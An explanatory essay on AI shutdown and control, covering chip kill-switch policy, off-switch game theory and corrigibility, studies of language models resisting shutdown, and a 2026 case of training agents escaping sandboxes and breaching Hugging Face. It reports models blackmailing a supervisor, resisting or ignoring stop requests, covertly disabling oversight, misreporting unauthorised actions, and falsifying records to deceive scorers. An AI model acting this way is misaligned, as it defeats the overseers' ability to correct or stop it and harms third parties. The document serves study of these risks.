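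Lawmakers have moved away from the off switch. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and rules to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. He expected the second to be technically harder. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, focuses on tracking. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the possible mechanisms, and estimates that running the scheme would require ten officials and cost $12 million through 2031.

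The version Representative Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), explicitly does not direct the government to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not mandate physical changes to chips for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Even if it prevented all chip smuggling, it would give nobody a new way to stop a dangerous system on an American company's domestic servers. In December, Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the defence bill for 2027 included language from the Chip Security Act.

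Tracking could still become the first part of a licensing scheme. An authority needs to know which chips have gone missing before it can sensibly refuse to renew their licenses, and it could use location checks to find out.

### Objections that engineers could partly meet

In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The feasibility of tracking settles little about an off switch, because a broken licence circuit stops the chip, while a broken tracker produces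 a false report.

The best-known case against an off switch is NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025), which describes built-in kill switches as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and as single points of failure. It compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it undermined users' trust.

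Part of NVIDIA's argument does not apply to the licence CNAS proposes. NVIDIA objects to controls that disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent, but buyers would know about the licence, and it would not require secret monitoring. NVIDIA also mentions hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, but CNAS would license only data-centre chips, which would leave most of that equipment unaffected.

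The argument about a shared vulnerability is stronger. A licensed chip has no "off" command for a hacker to send, but an attacker who prevented the authority from renewing licences until they expired would stop every chip that depended on them. Longer licences and backup channels reduce this danger but do not remove it.

The signing keys are another shared vulnerability. A thief who obtained one could issue unlimited licences, and Petrie's thousands of circuits would not help if they all accepted the same key. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards assumed to be independent. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working permanently once their licences ran out.

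Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, guarding the keys with specialised hardware, and splitting control of a key among several holders. He would also give each batch of chips its own key. With twenty equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5 percent of the chips. But these precautions partly conflict, because each backup that protects against destruction also gives a thief another target.

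Better engineering helps least with chips that have already been sold. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates that add a simple licence to exported chips, but smugglers have no reason to install them. New hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, old chips stay in use and every new chip needs a licence. Chips that work without a licence would still supply half of all computing power after one year and an eighth after three. Their shrinking share would make it harder to train the largest models in secret, but it would do much less to stop someone from running a stolen model, because one copy needs only a few chips.

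### Objections that are political

The rightful holder of a perfectly secure key can still misuse it. An authority that can refuse renewals to smugglers can also refuse them to a foreign hospital during a trade dispute, or to a domestic company that has angered the government. Engineers can limit what one official can do alone, but they cannot settle who should have that power. Petrie explicitly leaves open how the authority should decide, and mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible authorities.

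Foreign buyers have already shown their distrust. PC Gamer reported that China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA in 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden access, which the company denied. That dispute did not involve an actual licensing scheme, which would presumably meet more suspicion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that mandatory tracking alone could drive other countries away from American technology.

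Petrie proposes independent audits of the chip design and microscopic imaging of a sample of finished chips. These inspections could show buyers that the chips contain no secret off switch, but they could not assure buyers that the US government would never use the disclosed one.

Supporters also offer buyers something in return. The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill published by Rep. Huizenga's office, anticipated that better security could allow larger shipments and more flexible export rules. A country might accept a licence on those terms if it would otherwise get no advanced chips, but probably not if it could buy comparable chips elsewhere.

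CNAS was optimistic that chips from elsewhere would not undermine the scheme, because only a few allied countries controlled the supply chain for the most advanced ones. That control has been incomplete. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Huizenga's text would let the government waive its own requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American firms competing with foreign chips. A competitor selling chips without a licence could therefore weaken the scheme both by supplying buyers who want to avoid it and by giving the government a reason to relax it for everyone else.

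## Would an AI system let people switch it off?

Most of the controls described so far act from outside the model and don't depend on what it writes. They could still fail if an agent had enough access to disable a switch, or enough influence over its operators to keep them from using it. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its own shutdown. Since at least 2008, researchers have argued that capable agents would have a reason to resist shutdown, and some language models have since done so in tests.

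### Why many goals favour staying on

The standard argument starts from a system that picks whatever action it expects to serve its goal best. Such a system cannot work towards its goal once it is off, so staying on is useful to it for almost any goal, even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it under the name of instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

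Words like "goal" and "prefer" need not imply a mind. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses them for a system that merely acts as if it had preferences. He also shows where the argument stops. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent, but it doesn't know that people could turn it off and couldn't prevent them. A system has a reason to resist only if:

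- it can predict that people may switch it off
- it has some means of preventing this
- it chooses actions for their later effects
- resisting would serve everything it values better than complying would.

The last assumption is the most disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and respect for human wishes could be one of them. Staying on might then serve one goal and damage another. To predict resistance, we have to know what else the agent values and how much weight it gives each goal. Predicting resistance that leads to a catastrophe requires an even stronger assumption, because a catastrophe would also ruin most goals.

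Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assume it is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit that training. If one of these functions favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. A patient agent that follows this new function will avoid shutdown. The more states the agent can keep returning to, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown.

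Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Training shapes behaviour in new situations, so an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. This seems right, and it makes the theorems more a reason to test systems than a forecast of what they will do.

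### The Off-Switch Game

Although a goal can give a system a reason to disable its off switch, a different goal might give it a reason not to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

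Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8
- switch off: 0
- defer to a human who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The extra 3.2 is the harm avoided (0.4 × 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The robot keeps its switch working because the human's decision gives it useful information about whether the action is good.

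The result depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot certain that the action was worth +10 would gain nothing by asking, and even a small chance that the human would wrongly refuse would make asking worse than acting.

### A controller who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−8) = 6 − 9.2e.

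This falls below 2.8, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 3.2 / 9.2, or about 0.35. If the robot believes the human gets more than about 35 percent of these decisions wrong, it will prefer to bypass the human.

The threshold drops quickly as the robot becomes more confident. In the next table, the stakes stay at +10 and −8, and only the probability that the action is good changes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate above which it acts alone |
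|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is 99 percent sure would defer only to someone who was wrong less than once in a hundred decisions. Sometimes it should behave this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off.

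They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here Δ is the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option. The robot's estimate of the action's value has mean μ and variance σ². Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's real value. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Wängberg and colleagues extend the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). They find that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

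A single controller who is tired, poorly informed or deceived is more likely to misjudge an emergency. In the model, the system is also less likely to leave the decision to that person. One weakness can therefore remove two safeguards, the human's judgement and the system's deference, which makes this a common-cause failure.

The type of error also matters, because frequent false stops are what make bypassing the human attractive. If the human stops a good action with probability f and allows a bad one with probability m, deferring is worth 6 − 6f − 3.2m. If the human never makes a false stop, deferring is worth at least 2.8, however many necessary stops the human misses. A controller as reluctant as the airline pilots who abandon only 3 percent of unstable approaches would miss 97 percent of necessary stops, and deferring would still be worth about 2.9. So the robot has no reason to bypass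 a controller who approves nearly everything, although such a controller offers almost no protection.

In the model, the robot bypasses a human who errs too often, for the human's own good. But the robot relies on its own probability estimates, and the switch is there in case they are wrong. Suppose the robot is 60 percent confident of a good outcome when the true chance is 30 percent, and the human errs 40 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone is better than deferring to the human. At the true probability, acting alone has an expected value of −2.6, compared with about −0.4 for deferring.

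Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people want is harmless but useless, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledge that their robot learns about human wishes only from the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what people want from that source, and then decide for itself what to do.

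Another assumption in the model is that the robot tries to do what is best for the human. Thornley doubts that developers can rely on this. Training a modern AI system is a vast process of automated trial and error, and even the engineers who run it have little idea how the resulting system works internally.

### Corrigibility and safe interruption

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the idea its standard form in 2015. As Thorstad summarises their conditions, a corrigible system:

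- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a system's goal so that it would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this work was a system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no reason to resist its operators, but it has no reason to repair a broken switch either, so it fails the third condition. A trivial side benefit could also make it choose either option.

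The Off-Switch Game suggests why. If the robot treats the human's decision as a random event, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of 2.8 and 0, which can't exceed the 2.8 it expects from acting. Waiting is worthwhile only if the robot treats the decision as evidence about whether the action is good.

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied what a system learns when people keep interrupting it. If staff often halt a warehouse robot near the loading door, for example, the robot may learn to avoid the door or the staff. Orseau and Armstrong treat each interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour imposed from outside. If interruptions are not too frequent, certain learning methods still arrive at the behaviour that would have been best without interruptions. These "off-policy" methods can learn about one way of behaving while the system follows another.

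This keeps interruptions from distorting what the system learns, but it does not determine whether the system will end up allowing a shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call the two lines of work complementary. An agent that understands what a switch does may have a reason to disable it even if nobody has ever interrupted the agent.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He then proves three theorems about how hard it is to meet all three conditions together.

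The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers one outcome, pressed or unpressed, will try to bring it about. Only an agent with no preference between the two has nothing to gain from interfering. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If people have a 30 percent chance of pressing the button, leaving it alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If interfering cuts the chance to 10 percent, interfering is worth 9.4.

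According to the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to the third, patient agents will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and more patient agents will give up more. This is unwelcome because an agent needs patience to carry out a long project.

The theorems are meant to guide designers, who can be sure that an agent is shutdownable only if it violates at least one of the assumptions. On a first look, Thornley found no assumption for which it was clear both that an agent could learn to violate it while remaining useful and that violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable.

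Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may cause harm, and it makes interfering with the button an act of disobedience. An agent that cared about human wishes would take both into account. Thornley argues that training a reliable aversion to button-tampering would be difficult. Thorstad thinks this matters only if agents are already inclined to cause disasters and ignore warnings. But a kill switch is for cases where something has gone wrong with the system, which may include its respect for human wishes.

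Thornley himself proposes an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would try to do well in the time it had, but would not care how long that was. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds where they collect coins and can touch a button that delays the end of the game. The agents learned to do almost as well as possible for each length of game, and to choose between lengths more or less at random.

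Thorstad objects that this design makes agents perform worse. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two coins, but an agent that picks the length at random averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the random one would average 50.5. Part of that loss is deliberate, since the design is meant to stop agents from prolonging their own operation to achieve a goal. But the loss also occurs when the user would have been glad to let the agent continue.

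### Agents whose goal is to shut down

Another proposal, defended in Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), is to give an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. In the version described in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), shutdown is the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. The system runs inside two barriers. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, but the inner one is weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the system through to a simple, fast shutdown button just behind it. The system does useful work until it becomes dangerously capable, at which point it reaches the button and shuts itself down.

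A shutdown-seeking system is attractive because nobody has to notice the danger or decide what to do about it. As Conitzer says, when a design leaves the decision to people, they must judge the system correctly and then act on that judgement, although they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. A shutdown-seeking system would remove the single controller from the first three links of the chain.

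Conitzer calls the basic argument "anything but watertight", and the difficulties are serious:

- The system might choose a destructive route to shutdown, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off.
- Soares and colleagues objected that such a system would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks.
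- The designers have to anticipate every dangerous ability and give each one a quick way to the button.
- After a shutdown, the owners might simply strengthen the inner barrier and start the system again. If they did this repeatedly, the safety valve would be worthless.
- People might come to depend on the system for years before it finally found its way to the button.

Conitzer also doubts that developers can give a system such a precise goal. A system trained earlier to complete every task it received might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the secondary job. This worry is the closest to what researchers have seen in existing language models.

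### Palisade's experiment

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish first reported it in 2025 and published a fuller version in 2026. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer more problems.

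Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

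The instruction's effect also depended on where it appeared. Developers can place standing orders in a system prompt, which users don't see and which ranks above anything they type. Unexpectedly, Perez notes, most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt. He concludes that an instruction, however firm, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

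### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions?

A team at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation: the models had been instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which came first. When the team rewrote the instructions to settle this and to explain exactly how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models it tested. It stayed at zero even when the instructions said that a more capable system would replace the model. The models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the work.

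Thorstad gives three more reasons for caution: nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, the result comes from one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained after the models were given clear instructions came from Grok 4.

These results are strong evidence against a survival instinct, but much weaker evidence against the argument that many goals favour staying on, which doesn't assume an instinct. If that argument is right, an agent with an unfinished task will tend to avoid shutdown so it can finish, and that is what Palisade found. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

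The remaining disagreement is over how far instructions can be trusted to stop a model from resisting shutdown. If a model resists only because of the task a user set, the user can also tell it that shutdown takes priority. But an instruction may not override any goals of its own that a model acquired in training, and neither Palisade nor DeepMind tested that possibility.

One experiment suggests that an unfinished task is not the only reason a model might resist shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude 4 in a fictional company where a supervisor planned to shut it down, and the model tried to blackmail him. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still attempted blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the replacement system would have had the same aims. It could not tell whether this came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

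Other studies look for a bias in what models recommend. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023) used questionnaires and, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), found that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The later paper warns that such an answer does not show that a model has a motive or intention to preserve itself.

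Asking directly has another weakness, because a model may have learned to deny wanting to survive. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead showed 23 models test scores for an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice from the same scores, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model advised keeping the existing system when it played that system, but switching when it played the replacement.

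The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40 percent in 13 of the 23 models. Models were most biased when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which left room to argue about switching costs. Longer reasoning lowered the rate, from 77 percent in the ordinary version of one Qwen model to 33 percent in its reasoning version. The test shows that a model's advice about its own replacement can be biased. But a model that argues for whichever side it has been given may be playing a role, and giving biased advice is very different from disabling a switch.

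Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models acted to keep other models from shutting down. The researchers suggested that the models could be imitating human concern for others, or could be generally averse to harming other agents.

### More realistic tests in 2026

To avoid dramatic stories and ambiguous instructions, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven kinds of office and computing work, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In three of the tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with maintenance, cost or shutdown controls. In others, it meant actions such as taking another team's budget.

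The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 trials to 37 in 210. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it no longer helped with the task.

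That pattern fits the instrumental argument better than a general urge to stay on. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed, the model tried the approved route first. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding the models to report obstacles instead of working around them reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 trials to 4. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck also reduced shortcuts. Some models misdescribed what they had done, for example by saying that an unauthorised transfer had been approved.

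In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, with seven models and 63,000 trials. They took recordings of AI agents at work and, at various points, inserted a request to stop. Some recordings came from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and others from real developers' sessions. The requests took six forms, from a plain order to a warning that the computing budget was running out. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

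The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 percent of trials in all three settings, while Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. These rates are averages, and compliance was worse in some cases. Qwen failed to comply with 18 percent of plain orders to stop in the developers' sessions.

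Biyani and colleagues also tested the models with no signature to check. In a third set of tests, they hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result that the agent read while working, and the right response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
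| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When requests are unsigned, a model that readily obeys a real operator tends to obey an impostor too. Gemini was the most easily fooled, while Qwen was never fooled but ignored almost half of the genuine requests. The stop messages that Lee and colleagues put in web pages had a similar problem, because they halted harmless agents along with harmful ones. Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of unsigned requests but none of the signed ones. Much apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be reasonable suspicion.

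Suspicion does not explain all the failures. In the developers' sessions, 61 percent came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave a reason, they often put the task first or said that it was nearly finished. After one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In many failures, the agent gave no explanation and kept working.

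Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the benchmark recordings as tests. They rated the developers' sessions about as likely to be tests as they rated conversations from ordinary use. The 1.4 percent from the developers' sessions is therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour, at least in programming.

This rate is low, but too high for an emergency control. At the average rate, about 14 of every 1,000 agents asked to stop would carry on. Asking a model to stop therefore cannot replace a switch that shuts down the program running it.

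ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after it is asked to shut down. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score, which Biyani and colleagues list as a limitation. They also tested only goals that came from the assigned task, and a model that had acquired harmful goals in training might resist more. Perez cites earlier experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight and denied it when confronted. The operator of such an agent might see no reason to ask it to stop.

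## Would people notice the danger and act in time?

An operator can order a stop only after seeing a reason for one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff saw several reasons before they gave the order. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), agents in training first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. The company began stopping the test runs involved on 19 July, 54 days later. By then, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were running on machines that OpenAI controlled, where an AI system should be easiest to switch off, so most of the delay was the time people took to act.

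### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI model must break into practice software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but in May, agents in training had already begun leaving each other notes on an improvised message board.

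The table draws on OpenAI's public account and on the technical report that OpenAI released with it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach those who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
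| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
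| 20 July | Credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

Every control depends first on detecting the danger, and detection worked more than once. The next step, passing on the warning, failed in late May. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's own responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

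The decision on 27 June is the most troubling, because the responders knew what was happening and still saw no need to stop it. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One likely explanation is that a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so alarming activity can look like the test working. The operators at the DuPont plant in La Porte misread their pressure alarms similarly.

On 5 July staff stopped the damaged service but not the agents. They treated the incident as a security breach, closed the gap they had found and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

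Even on 19 July, the shutdown was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC and the first runs stopped at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, and took control of part of a research cluster. OpenAI had many copies of the model in use. It believed it had shut down every workload using that family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

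The attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI's staff stopping it. Many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, for reasons outside investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the events are presented. California sued the company in November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs of an escape in the preceding weeks. The state also says company officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem and that it had published a detailed account. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

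### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour but not the company's response. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

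The agents averaged about nine messages a minute, day and night, for more than five days. Nobody could have supervised them by reading the messages as they came in. Even afterwards, the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

The agents were mainly trying to score well. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked out the expected answers by cheating. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found those answers, so they broke into Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the attack could not have improved any score.

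So staff watching for a hostile AI would have been looking for the wrong thing. The test itself contained a more ordinary warning sign. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. ExploitGym had already stated that some tasks might be impossible.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, apparently to practise deceiving the scorer rather than people. But OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Whether agents altered these records matters because anyone deciding whether an alarm is genuine will rely on them.

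### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but it was not running them on these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

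OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which review its reasoning and actions.
2. If the monitoring turns up concerning activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
3. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
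4. Unless those teams can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step makes a pause the default when responders are uncertain. Previously, an uncertain responder could leave a run going, and someone who wanted to stop it had to make the case. On 27 June, the responders asked whether the activity was serious enough to stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to ask whether the alarm was false. The alarm was real, so the run would have paused, provided the system had put the alert in the most severe category.

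Suppose OpenAI gets 100 severe alerts, 10 of them genuine, and staff correctly resolve 60 within the half hour. If genuine and false alarms are equally hard to resolve, 4 of the 40 unresolved alerts are genuine.

| What happens to unresolved alerts | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues | 4 | 0 |
| The run pauses | 0 | 36 |

The new default is better if a missed stop does more than nine times as much harm as a false one. This condition is probably easy to meet for a research run that might attack another company, since a false stop wastes some computing time and delays an experiment. It would be harder to meet for a system that hospitals were using.

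OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company developed the system after learning what such an incident looks like, and the next one may look different.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the agents it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. The expense gives every developer a reason to leave work that it considers low-risk unmonitored, which is how OpenAI missed these tests.

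### Why OpenAI wants automatic shutdown

The procedure protects against indecision but is not yet fail-safe, because someone still has to order the pause, and that person may never answer. OpenAI is therefore building a system to end a test automatically if staff do not respond to a page soon enough. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the company told members of Congress in September it was working on automated shutdown.

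The main reason is speed. Even if both 30-minute targets are met, a dangerous run may continue for an hour after the monitors first detect it. Stopping the agents within an hour would have been soon enough in July. They took nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face machine to high-level control of several groups of machines, and on 19 July more than two and a half hours passed between the alert and when the stored secrets were read. More capable agents may need less than an hour.

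Automatic shutdown also needs tools that can quickly stop all the affected runs. Without them, an automatic decision would take effect no faster than a human one. In July, responders could not quickly halt every run of one kind, so OpenAI is building tools to stop tests across the company by task, type of agent or type of work.

The drawback is that nobody is left to catch a false alarm. In practice, the monitor becomes the single controller, and any danger it misses will continue until a person notices.

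### The two-week training pause

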